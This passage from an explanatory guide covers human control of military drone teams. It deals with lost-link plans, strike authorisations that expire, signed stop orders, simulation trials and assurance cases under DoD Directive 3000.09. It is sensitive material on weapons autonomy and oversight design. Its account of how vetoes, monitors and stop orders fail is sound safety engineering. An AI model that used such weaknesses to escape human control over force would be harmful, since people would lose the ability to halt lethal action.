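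The hardest choice is whether a drone may continue an attack that a person has authorised. If every attack stopped when the radio failed, any tank crew with a jammer could protect itself. Armed forces already use missiles that guide themselves after launch, and a person who has just studied a current image may have made a sound decision. But once contact is lost, nobody can cancel the attack if the tank's crew surrenders. The analyst Samuel Bendett points out in Defense News' *European drone builders tinker with AI in navigation and targeting* (2025) that the strike would rely only on data stored on the drone, while battlefield conditions change quickly.

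Finishing an attack on a target already chosen is easier to justify than choosing a new one. The U.S. Department of Defense made this distinction in its 2012 directive for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what a person has selected. If such a weapon on an uncrewed aircraft lost communications, the directive barred it from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that directive, so a buyer should use the newer wording.

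The unarmed patrol could use this plan:

| Time since last contact | What the drone does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | Carries on with its current task | The operator sees the age of the last message |
| 10 seconds to 4 minutes | Stops following anyone, goes back to its own stretch and records | After two minutes, the operator sends guards to the stretch |
| Over 4 minutes | Flies home in its turn, on its own route and at its own height | Guards watch the stretch until a drone is back in contact |

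### Giving an authorisation an end

Nobody can add a condition to an authorisation after the link fails, so it has to contain its limits from the start. For an armed drone in the other unit, it might read:

*The drone may strike the truck shown in image 4471 once, within 100 metres of the truck's position in that image and no more than 60 seconds after the camera took it. If the drone cannot establish that every condition holds, it shall not strike.*

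The authorisation covers only "the truck", because a similar one may park in the same place. If the drone loses sight of the truck for more than a few seconds, the permission should end, because any truck it finds afterwards may be a different one. Only one named drone may strike, and only once, so jamming can't lead to several drones each making a strike. The drawback of limiting the place is that a truck driving at 15 metres per second leaves the circle in under seven seconds. To attack it further down the road, the operator has to look again and give a new authorisation.

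The 60 seconds should run from when the drone took the image the operator saw. If the clock started when the link failed, a drone could act on an approval that was already several minutes old. If the operator takes 20 seconds to decide and the approval takes five seconds to arrive, 35 seconds remain. To measure this, the drone stamps the image with the reading from its own timer, the approval returns the stamp, and the drone compares it with the timer's current reading. This requires neither satellite time nor a clock shared with the base.

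Short permissions also take up operators' attention. If an operator must spend 20 seconds rechecking the target for each renewal, they can maintain only three 60-second permissions, with no time for anything else. Software could renew permissions automatically while the link works, but then a permission would appear up to date even though nobody had rechecked the target.

### What can change in a minute

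At 15 metres per second, a drone can fly 900 metres in 60 seconds. Without a limit on location, it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which covers about 2.5 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the time, to about 10 square kilometres after two minutes and 64 after five. If the drone's speed is measured through the air, a wind of 5 metres per second also shifts the one-minute circle 300 metres downwind. The 100-metre limit in the authorisation reduces the area in which the drone may strike to about 0.03 square kilometres.

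Someone on foot can cover 90 metres in the minute between the last check and the explosion. If the weapon can injure people within 20 metres, anyone within 110 metres of the truck at the last check could be in danger. A car travelling at 15 metres per second could reach the danger area from 920 metres away. The operator therefore has to look at the paths and roads leading to the target as well as the target itself. The situation can also change with almost no movement, for example if the driver climbs out with raised hands.

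A commander can use local observations to choose the time limit. Suppose people enter the danger area at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that someone enters within 60 seconds of the last check is about 10%, and within five minutes it is 39%. As a useful extra check, the drone may detect the newcomer with its own camera and stop the attack, but recognition software that misses crawling intruders can also miss a child who is crawling.

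### What developers report

Auterion's software ran on every drone in the American three-drone trial. Chip.pl reports that each drone pursues its task without the operator, but this is a claim about the design, and the article does not say that anyone cut the link during the trial. Auterion's release calls the setting "contested" but does not mention a lost link, and neither does the official who confirmed other details to DefenseScoop. A buyer should also ask whether "pursue its task" means finishing a strike on the tank the operator chose or searching for another tank when that one has gone.

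DARPA tested the problem more directly in its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave the aircraft objectives. When communications degraded or failed, the aircraft continued "without live human direction" and engaged both planned targets and "pop-up" ones that appeared during the mission. Simulated air defences protected the targets.

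In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 virtual ones. DARPA (2019) reports that the aircraft carried out their objectives even when communications and satellite navigation were unavailable, whereas earlier systems fell back on their last programmed mission. Raytheon wrote the software, and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory provided the network that simulated the threats. DARPA's account is first-hand but not independent, because DARPA funded the work. Neither announcement gives the number of missed or mistaken targets.

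CODE is good evidence that aircraft can keep cooperating without their operator, but much weaker evidence that they should be allowed to attack while out of contact. An aircraft that engages a pop-up target without contact may be attacking something no person has selected, which the 2012 directive ruled out for semi-autonomous weapons. The test aircraft were also about a tenth as fast as those DARPA had in mind. An aircraft ten times as fast can reach an area 100 times as large before the same permission expires.

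In the 2026 Swedish trial, a single drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important target, flew to it and dropped an explosive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. The mission took less than 320 seconds. People had set the limits beforehand, including by drawing a map, according to the headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Tom's Hardware also reports that the drone did not need its radio link to finish the mission, but that a pilot stood by as a failsafe.

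Scaleout, which developed the drone's AI, explains in *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) that when such a drone loses sight of a target, it flies to the target's last known position and searches again. Scaleout says the estimated positions were accurate to within one or two metres in a winter test, which Tom's Hardware treats as a separate flight. That accuracy helps the drone find a vehicle but doesn't establish whether attacking the vehicle is still right. The software also stores the time of the last sighting and a confidence level for it, which designers could use to end a pursuit. Most of the technical detail comes from Scaleout, including the demonstration video that Tom's Hardware describes.

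### Stopping every drone

An enemy who could forge a stop order could ground the whole patrol, so the drones have to check who sent it. The base can digitally sign each order with a secret key. The drones carry only a public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so capturing one drone doesn't let the enemy command the other seven. Each order also needs a higher number than the last. Otherwise, an enemy could record a genuine "resume patrol" order and replay it after the operator has told the drones to stop.

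The order then has to reach all eight drones. If each drone has a 90% chance of receiving one transmission, independently of the others, the chance that all eight receive it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. After three transmissions it is 99%. The assumption of independence fails under jamming, because a drone that misses the first message will probably miss the next two for the same reason. Other drones can pass the order on, but a drone that is completely cut off can obey only limits already stored on board, so an authorisation needs an end time even when the stop button works.

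Each drone should send one confirmation when it receives the order to stop and another when it has stopped. If no confirmation arrives from one drone in a team of eight, either the order or the reply may have been lost, and the operator can't tell which. The screen should show "seven stopped, one unknown", and people should treat the unknown drone as still flying. The area where it could be keeps growing until the drone reaches its boundary or runs out of battery.

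When separated groups of drones reconnect, they can hold contradictory orders. Suppose an operator orders all eight drones to stop, but only drones 1 to 4 receive the order. Two minutes later, a colleague at another control station, who has not heard about the stop, tells drones 5 to 8 to continue. If the drones follow the newest order when the groups reconnect, drones 1 to 4 will start moving again. A stop should instead override every other order until a named person who has seen both orders cancels it. Expired permissions must stay expired, even if another drone still has a copy.

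Drones can safely combine their observations if each observation keeps its original time. Scaleout's software stores detections while a link is down and shares them when the link returns. Tom's Hardware reports that in a later test with computers on the ground, a unit that had been cut off sent its status first, then critical alerts, then routine data. A drone team should send cancellations and stop orders before all of these, so that no drone acts on an old detection that a person has already rejected.

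Hovering may not be safe for an armed drone. Its battery will eventually run out, and if it returns home, it brings a live warhead back to its own side. If it lands beside a road, a passer-by may find it. The drone should first make the weapon unable to fire or explode, if its design allows this, then fly to ground that people have cleared and marked for the purpose and report whether the weapon is safe. "Cease attack", "hold" and "land" should be separate orders, since an operator who wants to prevent a strike may not want the drone to land where it is.

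A stop order can also arrive too late. With the braking figures used for the patrol, a drone needs 30 metres to stop, a distance it covers in two seconds at full speed. An attacking drone that receives the order within 30 metres of its target can only turn away, so planners need to choose a clear direction for the turn beforehand. No order can recall a bomb that the drone has already released.

### A test sequence

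The base can run these tests in simulation first, then repeat some of them in flight with dummy weapons. Before each test starts, evaluators should write down the required result.

1. **One drone.** Cut drone 5's link for five seconds, then for two minutes, then until it lands. It should ignore the first cut and follow the plan in the others.
2. **One direction.** Block orders to drone 5 but leave its video working. The screen must show within ten seconds that it is no longer receiving them.
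3. **A split.** Separate the team into two groups of four, sound an alarm where their stretches meet and correct a label in one group only. Count breaches of the minimum distance, unwatched stretches and old labels that survive reconnection.
4. **The whole team.** Cut off all eight drones and jam satellite navigation at the same time. They must stay apart and land with battery to spare.
5. **An old authorisation.** Approve a simulated strike and cut the link. In separate runs, move the target 150 metres, replace it with a similar vehicle and wait 61 seconds. Any simulated release is a failure. In another run, move a mannequin towards the target and record whether the drone breaks off.
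6. **A stop.** Order all eight drones to stop while one is out of range. The screen must show that drone as unknown. Then send a forged stop and replay an old "resume". The drones must reject both.
7. **Reconnection.** Give the two groups opposite orders and restore the link. The stop must win, and both operators must see the conflict.

Evaluators should then combine the tests, because an enemy may well jam the radio during an alarm or a shift change. They should not tell the operator which failure comes next or when. An operator who expects the link to fail will notice the failure much sooner than one who is busy watching someone at the fence.

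## Building a simulation realistic enough to test the team and its operator

The base cannot fly enough tests to rely on live results alone. If a drone team fails in a fraction p of its missions, the chance of n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. This rule gives the handover test's figures of 300 clean runs for a failure rate below 1% and about 3,000 for a rate below 0.1%. At four one-hour patrols a night, 3,000 patrols take 750 nights. If a patrol fails and the engineers change the software, the count starts again.

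Simulation can run faster than real time, though adding drones slows it down. Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues (2026), in *aerial-autonomy-stack*, ran six simulated drones with cameras and laser scanners on one powerful laptop at 1.74 times real speed. Two separate simulations of three drones each reached a combined seven times real speed, but drones in separate simulations can't collide with each other. At 1.74 times real speed, 3,000 hours of patrol would take 72 days on one laptop, or under four days on 20. Eight drones would take longer than six. Tests with a human operator can't be sped up this way, because the operator needs an hour to supervise an hour's patrol.

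The 3/n rule holds only for the conditions in the sample. Suppose the patrol fails on one foggy night in five and never on a clear one, and one night in 20 is foggy. The overall failure rate is then 1%. If every simulated night is clear, 3,000 runs will produce no failures and appear to show a rate below 0.1%. The runs must also differ. Repeating one scenario with the same wind, timing and random numbers gives the same result each time, so 3,000 repeats count as one run.

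More runs do not correct a mistake in the simulator either. Suppose the simulated drones brake at 5 metres per second squared, but the real ones manage only 4 in a tailwind. Two simulated drones fly head-on, each at 15 metres per second, and detect each other 65 metres apart. They take half a second to react, then brake and stop 5 metres apart. The real ones, with the same reaction time, need 71 metres to stop, so they collide. A million runs would give the same wrong answer as a hundred, with a narrower margin of error.

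### What the simulation has to contain

**Flight and weather.** A patrol drone flying at 15 metres per second takes 100 seconds to return from 1.5 kilometres away in still air. Against a headwind of 10 metres per second, its ground speed drops to 5 metres per second and the return takes 300 seconds. If the drone turns for home with three minutes of battery left, it will arrive in a simulation without wind but run out of power on the way in that headwind.

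**Sensors.** Panerati and colleagues simulate cameras with images 320 pixels wide to save computing time, while the real camera in their tests records images 1,280 pixels wide. Across a 100-degree view, a person half a metre wide at 50 metres fills about two pixels in the smaller image and seven in the larger one, so recognition software could miss someone in the simulation whom it would find in reality. Making recognition easier in the simulation than in reality is more dangerous. If the simulator gives the software the correct label for every figure, nobody will see the software mistake three guards for intruders.

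**Radio.** An auction between drones always settles on a winner when messages are instant and perfect, but with a two-second delay, two drones can set off for the same alarm before either receives the other's bid. Some radio problems appear only at scale. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that one of the teams in DARPA's OFFSET programme learned from a live exercise that its original network did not scale well, and could field larger swarms only after that. The paper's team tested at five urban ranges over four years.

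Besides intruders, the simulation needs civilian walkers, guards who change their route and guards whose transmitters have failed, in roughly the proportions found at the base. If every simulated person is an intruder, software that labels everyone an intruder gets a perfect score.

A realistic simulation needs an intruder who adapts to the patrol. An intruder who always walks to the nearest fence tests only the patrol's response to that route. A real intruder may notice that an alarm in the north-east draws cameras away from the south-west, and set off an alarm there as a diversion. Software can search for such tricks, but a person who plays the intruder after watching earlier runs will probably find some that the software misses.

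If the simulation leaves out the other unit's aircraft, it will never show a patrol drone swerving to avoid one of them and cutting across the path of another patrol drone.

If the simulated operator answers every request instantly, no queue forms, so identifications never miss their 60-second deadline. A simulated operator who never intervenes is also misleading, because real operators often rescue missions that the software has got into trouble.

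### From software to live flight

The simplest simulations move dots around a grid. They can run thousands of task allocations in minutes, but a dot can stop instantly and has no battery wiring, propellers or autopilot. The next step is software in the loop, in which the real autopilot code flies a simulated aircraft. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) describes this step for five delivery drones and accurately calls the result "sim-to-sim validation". A single program made the decisions for all five drones and cancelled conflicting moves before sending them out. The test therefore could not show what happens when each drone decides on its own computer, using delayed information about the others.

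Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real parts to a simulated world. Panerati and colleagues first add the small computer that each drone carries, because recognition software that is fast on a desktop machine may slow down when the onboard computer gets hot or runs short of memory. They then replace the network cable between the drones' computers with the radios intended for the mission, so the simulated drones are subject to real interference and lost messages. They had yet to check the whole arrangement in outdoor flights.

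A real drone can also fly in a simulated place. In *E2E-Fly* (2026), a quadrotor flies in an empty room whose cameras track its movements, while a computer generates the scenery it would see from each position. If the drone misjudges a simulated wall, it flies through empty air instead of crashing. This tests the drone's real motors and reactions together, but not how it handles dirt on the lens or glare from a floodlight.

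The last step before a fully live exercise mixes real and simulated aircraft. The British Army plans to do this in its next swarm experiment, to reach the numbers that might fly in combat. Mixed exercises can understate crowding. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain that the virtual drones in their OFFSET team's exercises neither got in the way of the real ones nor suffered congestion themselves. If the patrol flew four real drones and four virtual ones this way, only six of its 28 pairs could get in each other's way. The exercise would test the operator's workload with eight drones, but crowding among only the four real ones.

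A patrol of eight is small enough to fly entirely with real drones at least some of the time. According to Janes, a consortium developing a British test bed for drone swarms held an eight-vehicle test in April 2026, with pilots standing by.

### A digital twin with a scripted supervisor

A digital twin is a simulation that reproduces a particular system closely enough for engineers to test changes on it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for two drones and a ground vehicle that protect a stretch of coast from a small intruding aircraft. The twin runs the real code of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, and connects its parts with ROS 2, a standard set of robotics software. A mission can start only after radar and radio detection agree, a camera confirms the intruder and a supervisor authorises a response. Each vehicle has a simulated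 safety board that can block dangerous commands.

The researchers tested three situations in which no mission should start. In one the sensors disagreed, in another the camera's confirmation came too late, and in the third the supervisor refused. No mission started in 20 runs of each. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in each situation could still be as high as 15%, and the upper end of the researchers' own interval is 16%. Each situation tests a different safeguard, so pooling the 60 runs to get a bound of 5% could hide a weakness in one of them.

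The result was clearer when the researchers deliberately tampered with the software that steers a drone. The drone hit a building in all ten runs when the tampered software also applied the veto, but stopped about six metres short in all ten when a separate program applied it. Hundreds of runs are not necessary to establish a difference that large.

The twin also exposed a fault that nobody had planned to test for. An early version kept issuing new missions for the same intruder and assigning each to the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both drones converged on it and collided. The safety boards were working, but each drone measured distance with a single forward-pointing laser beam, and the other drone approached from outside the beam. If the simulator had given each drone its neighbour's exact position, the crash might never have appeared.

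In tests that delayed the supervisor's answer, missions started in every run when the answer took up to ten seconds and in none when it took 20, because the evidence had expired by then. Evidence should expire, but with this setting it would expire before the patrol's operator could authorise a typical request, which takes 20 seconds.

In all these runs, however, the supervisor was a script. When the researchers fed in forged detections of an aircraft that did not exist, the system reported a confirmed threat in all ten runs with each script. A mission followed in every run where the script approved it and in none where the script rejected it. The test shows that the software follows the supervisor's answer, but not whether a person would have spotted the forgery, which is what matters for oversight.

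Borghoff and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. The simulator generates detections from the intruder's true position, so the twin can't measure how accurate a real detector would be. The safety boards share a computer with the software they are supposed to restrain. The intruder flies at a constant speed on a preset path. When it came from behind or from far to the east, the camera never captured it, and a real intruder could discover and exploit these blind spots.

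They also found that faults in their testing scripts had caused an incomplete run and some extreme delays, which they had at first blamed on the system. They now check every run automatically before counting it, for example to confirm that all programs share one clock. The patrol's evaluators need the same check, because a run would look perfectly safe if the script failed to launch the intruder.

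### Real people in HARIS

The Human And Robot Interactive Swarm simulator (HARIS) makes the opposite compromise, with real people and simplified drones. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a web application that several people can use at once. In the paper's example, five drones visit 12 places on a map that might contain casualties. The drones divide up the places themselves, and the operator can reassign them. As a drone approaches a place, its simulated camera image sharpens, and the operator can answer "casualty" or "no casualty" early so that the drone need not finish the trip. HARIS can also connect to physical drones.

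This captures a real dilemma for the patrol's operator, who can answer now from a blurred image or wait for a better one. The score is less suitable, because it multiplies classifications per minute by accuracy and can favour a hasty operator. Someone who makes four classifications a minute with 75% accuracy scores 3.0 despite making one mistake a minute. Someone who makes three a minute with 95% accuracy scores only 2.85, despite making just one mistake every six or seven minutes. A base should report speed and each type of mistake separately.

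The parcel-delivery experiment with 60 people, in which a forecast helped them finish on time, also used HARIS. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues added 120 people and a control, a random forecast that looked real. It always predicted that the mission would end in 200 to 400 seconds, even when only one parcel was left.

In the original experiment, 46 of 60 people finished on time with the real forecast and 29 without one. In a new group of 60, 46 finished with a fake forecast and 25 without one. By this measure, random numbers were as helpful as a mathematical model. But with the real forecast, 35 people finished on time and within 10% of the budget, compared with 25 with the fake one. The researchers suspect that the fake forecast frightened people into adding drones. The patrol's trials should therefore include a fake version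 of any new aid and measure more than whether the mission succeeded.

Only 3% of the 180 participants had first-hand experience of drones, and each mission lasted at most six minutes. The drones followed simple physics and never failed unexpectedly. The seven-second clips used in the swarm-size studies by Hunt and colleagues also came from HARIS. Short sessions with members of the public are an easy way to compare displays, but they can't show how a trained soldier behaves four hours into a shift.

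Questionnaires about trust and workload don't measure how well an operator performs the task. In an experiment reported in *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues, 2023), people who received better data trusted the swarm more and reported a higher workload, but did not correctly identify significantly more casualties.

### Trials with trained operators

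A scripted operator doesn't get tired during a night shift, get bored, or freeze when something unexpected happens. It also doesn't defer to the software because it has been right 200 times, or to a commander who sounds certain on the radio. Programmers could add a random delay and an error rate, but they would first need trials with people to know what numbers to use.

The patrol's trials should use the people who will do the job, after their normal training and on the real display. Suppose the base has 12 operators and gives each of them five four-hour simulated shifts. Most of these shifts involve only routine checks, foxes and the occasional walker, but in one, something serious goes wrong late in the shift. The quiet hours are expensive, but without them operators would be waiting for an incident, and the trial would not show how they perform on an ordinary shift. Evaluators can compare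 how quickly and accurately each operator handles ordinary requests in the first hour and in the fourth.

Surprises are even harder to test, because each works only once per operator. An operator who has seen three guards mislabelled as intruders will look for it next time, and will probably tell colleagues. So 12 operators give only 12 observations of a particular surprise. If all 12 handle it correctly, the share of such operators who would get it wrong could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence (the approximate 3/n rule gives 25%). Having each operator make 100 ordinary decisions adds information about ordinary decisions, but the sample is still 12 people.

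As in the planted-error tests, errors in the software's advice should be as rare as they are in service. The operator should also have other duties, as real operators do, such as answering calls from guards, filling in the log and handing over to a colleague halfway through an alarm. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes SUSIE, a simulator that suits this kind of trial. One person secures an area with a swarm of drones, while researchers control where and when targets appear and record what the person does. Evaluators can therefore give every operator the same event at the same moment, with and without a telephone call.

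The simulation has to reproduce the mission's time pressure. It should enforce the patrol's 60-second deadline for identifications and 30-second limit on the age of a sighting, and an intruder should keep walking while the operator thinks. Borghoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones. A trial that pauses while the operator decides would not show this effect.

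Evaluators also need to know what the operator understood. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025) measured this in a search task, using participants' own ratings and factual questions, and found that actual knowledge of the situation contributed to performance. But interrupting a quiet shift with questions makes the operator more alert, so evaluators should save the questions for after the serious event or for separate sessions.

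Scripts are still useful for comparison. Evaluators can replay each scenario with one script that approves everything and another that rejects everything. If the script that approves everything does as well as the trained operators, either the scenario contains no problems for a person to catch or the operators are missing the ones it contains.

### Checking the simulator against a live trial

The OFFSET exercise at Fort Campbell allowed a rare comparison between a simulated swarm and a real one. Brown and Adams studied congestion and counted a "blockage" whenever something in a drone's way kept it from finding a path. They took the plan from the shift on 16 November 2021, removed the virtual vehicles and ground robots, and ran it 20 times in their simulator.

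At the start of the mission, the real swarm had 31 blockages, and the simulated swarm had an average of 38, with a standard deviation of about nine. The real swarm had 195 blockages that lasted less than 30 seconds, compared with an average of 203 in the simulation. The real and simulated minute-by-minute counts had a correlation of 0.82. These results are encouraging for a simulator that gave every type of drone the same flight characteristics.

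The mismatches are just as useful. They show the effect of leaving the enemy and the commander out of the simulator. Many simulated drones got stuck around one building where the real swarm had no blockages, because simulated enemy defences in the exercise had put the real drones out of action before they could crowd together. The real commander also nudged and stopped drones to clear jams, then sent others elsewhere, which spread blockages over a wider area.

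Correlation can be high even when the predicted numbers are wrong. A simulator that predicted exactly half the real number of blockages in every minute would have a perfect correlation of 1. The comparison also covers only the first hour of one shift, and the researchers ran it after they knew what had happened. They had few other shifts to choose from. On the later days when two teams flew together, the logs mixed both teams' vehicles, which were hard to separate.

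Choosing the wrong measure can be worse than having too little data. In simulations before the exercise, placing drones two metres apart at launch produced some of the longest blockages. It also produced the fewest of any spacing, because drones stuck at the launch site never got far enough to meet new obstacles, so counting blockages would make this spacing look safest. Counting coverage gaps on the patrol would mislead in the same way, because one gap of an hour counts as less than two gaps of five minutes.

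The patrol's engineers should therefore write down their predictions before a live trial. Suppose the simulator predicts that no stretch will go unwatched for longer than 190 to 230 seconds. In the live patrol, one stretch goes unwatched for 262 seconds, which breaks the four-minute limit. The flight logs show that drones on the west side were flying into a headwind. The engineers add wind to the simulator, and it now produces a longest gap of 260 seconds.

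The simulator's agreement with the earlier trial proves very little, because the developers adjusted the simulator until it matched. They need to predict the results of a new trial, on another night with a different wind, and make no changes to the simulator until those results are in. If they give 90% ranges for 20 measurements, about 18 of the measurements should fall within their ranges. The ranges also need to be narrow enough to be useful, since a range of one to ten minutes would nearly always be right.

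The operator's part of the simulation also needs to be checked against live missions. If people identify a figure in 18 seconds in the simulator but take 27 on a live patrol, perhaps because real video breaks up, the simulated queue is too short. Live trials can't directly confirm a failure rate of 0.1%, but they can check the quantities that lead to failures, such as braking distances, message delays and answering times. These checks cover only the conditions tested, so a simulator checked in light winds has not been validated for gales.

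### Scenarios for the base patrol

Each scenario below has separate criteria for the drones and the operator, because a team can fly perfectly even when its operator approves a mistake.

| Scenario | The drones pass if they | The operator passes if they |
|---|---|---|
| **Quiet night.** After three and a half uneventful hours, someone crawls towards the south-west fence | Leave no stretch unwatched for over four minutes and raise an alert before the person reaches the fence | Identify the person within 60 seconds and send guards |
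| **Guards' detour.** Three guards walk outside the fence, one with a dead transmitter | Count copied labels as one observation and block the report | Call the guard post and send no report to the armed unit |
| **Decoy.** One person sets off alarms in the north-east while a partner waits for a gap in the south-west | Keep both sides within the four-minute limit | Refuse a longer gap, or send guards to cover it first |
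| **Village fair.** Forty walkers triple the requests, and one target report is wrong | Merge duplicates, put urgent requests first and leave unanswered people "unidentified" | Reject the wrong report and hand over four drones when a colleague arrives |
| **Storm.** Gusts reach 12 metres per second with two drones far from home | Keep their minimum distance and land with battery to spare | Send guards to the stretches that will go unwatched |
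| **Stray drone.** An aircraft from the other unit crosses the boundary without identification | Keep clear of it without endangering a third drone | Call the other unit and do not report the aircraft as hostile |
| **Jamming.** The team splits into two groups during an alarm | Follow the lost-contact plan | Treat silent drones as still flying and send guards after two minutes |

To test the drones, engineers can run each of the seven scenarios 300 times with scripted operators, varying the wind, timing, routes and faults, for 2,100 runs in all. If none of a scenario's 300 runs breaches a safety limit, that supports a breach rate below 1% for that scenario. Engineers should keep each scenario's results separate, because 1,800 clean runs in the other six do not make up for collisions in the storm scenario. Recognition software will always miss some people, so the commander needs to set a minimum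 detection rate below 100% for the crawling intruder scenario.

There will be much less evidence about operators. To support the claim that operators mistakenly send the guards' report less than 5% of the time, about 60 of them would each have to face the detour once without a single mistake. Few bases have that many operators, but several bases with the same system could pool their trials. The base can also depend less on one person by requiring the guard post to release the blocked report. An operator who skips the telephone call then can't send it, and engineers can test that block 3,000 times.

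Developers who know all seven scenarios will tune the software to pass them, and operators will hear about them from one another. So the evaluators should keep a few additional scenarios secret and let the person playing the intruder choose their own route.

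## Approving a drone team and checking it in service

After the trials, someone has to decide whether the results justify flying the patrol over real guards and walkers. The reasoning for that decision goes in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Test reports alone are not enough, because they don't show why 300 clean runs in a simulator are evidence that the patrol will be safe on a foggy night.

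### An assurance case for the base patrol

The case starts with a claim that could turn out to be false. "The patrol is safe" is too vague to test. A better version is: *Eight drones running software version 4.2, under one trained operator with a colleague on call, can watch the perimeter without colliding, leaving their area or reporting friendly people to the armed unit more often than the commander has agreed to accept.*

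The next part of the case is the operating conditions, which for the patrol might be gusts of no more than 12 metres per second, a working transmitter on every guard, and the other unit's drones in their own block of airspace. The shift leader must be able to check each condition before take-off. If any condition isn't met, the case doesn't apply and the drones stay on the ground.

The engineers then divide the claim into parts and attach evidence to each. The results in this sketch are invented.

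| Part of the claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The drones stay apart and inside their area | 300 clean simulated runs of each scenario; braking distances measured on real drones | All the live flights took place in light winds |
| No stretch goes unwatched for over four minutes unless the operator agrees | The same runs; camera logs from 20 nights of live trials | The live trials never had two drones out of service at once |
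| The armed unit very rarely receives a report of friendly people | 3,000 clean tests of the software that blocks reports near guards; operators caught 40 of 50 planted errors | Every test used correct guard positions |
| Lost contact does not endanger anyone | The lost-contact tests, in simulation and in flight | An enemy's jammer may be stronger than the testers' |

The weakest part is the claim about friendly people. The supplier might argue that three barriers protect a guard mislabelled as an intruder. The software block fails at most one time in 1,000, the operator misses one error in five, and the commander who would order force also misses one in five. Multiplying these gives 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00004, or one mislabelled guard in 25,000 becoming a target.

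That multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose a guard leaves the transmitter in a truck. The transmitter keeps sending a fresh position, so the software does not block the report. The operator's and commander's maps both show the guard in the truck, a kilometre from the figure at the fence. If this happens in one case in 100, and the operator and commander each miss the error four times in five, the chance is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064, or one in 156. That is 160 times the supplier's figure, and the 3,000 tests could not have revealed it.

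One fix is for the guard post to radio every guard before any report about people on foot goes out. If the call catches 19 of these 20 errors, the chance falls to about one in 3,100, but the report is delayed by up to a minute. The assessors should then look for a fault that would make both the map and the call fail, such as a duty roster that omits visiting troops.

People who already believe a system is safe tend to write poor assurance cases. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case contained many errors, and that those involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe. The base should therefore pay someone outside the project to look for weaknesses in the assurance case, and should treat any they find as a worthwhile result of that spending.

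### The American directive

The main American rules are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people can apply this judgement through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person does not have to approve each attack. It adds that the appropriate level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

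The directive does not require a human operator in the loop. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how officials may approve one. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told the news site NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

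The testing rules require a weapon to work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. It must complete attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers have to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which for a drone team means testing the drones together. The definition of failure includes human error, jamming and decoys, so a team that attacks a decoy has failed even if every drone worked as designed.

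The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The research chief must also approve it before development, and the acquisition chief before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but since the 2026 defence act the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of any waiver.

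Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, do not need this review. Neither do supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects, not people, as targets.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so the camera patrol needs no approval under it, even though a false report could lead an armed unit to shoot a guard. The patrol could lose that exemption if it sent its reports directly to an armed drone, much as it could under the United Nations text. A sensible base would still apply the directive's testing rules to the patrol.

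The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is also hard to apply to drone teams. Like the United Nations text, the directive accepts a particular formation as a selected target but not a whole class of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. At 10 metres per second, a tank could be 12 kilometres away by then, and the drones might find other tanks that were never part of the formation. Permissions that expire after a minute or two would avoid the problem.

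Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text at the Pentagon and co-wrote the automation-bias survey, told NOTUS that the directive's drafters had made it adaptable to new technology. He was not very worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

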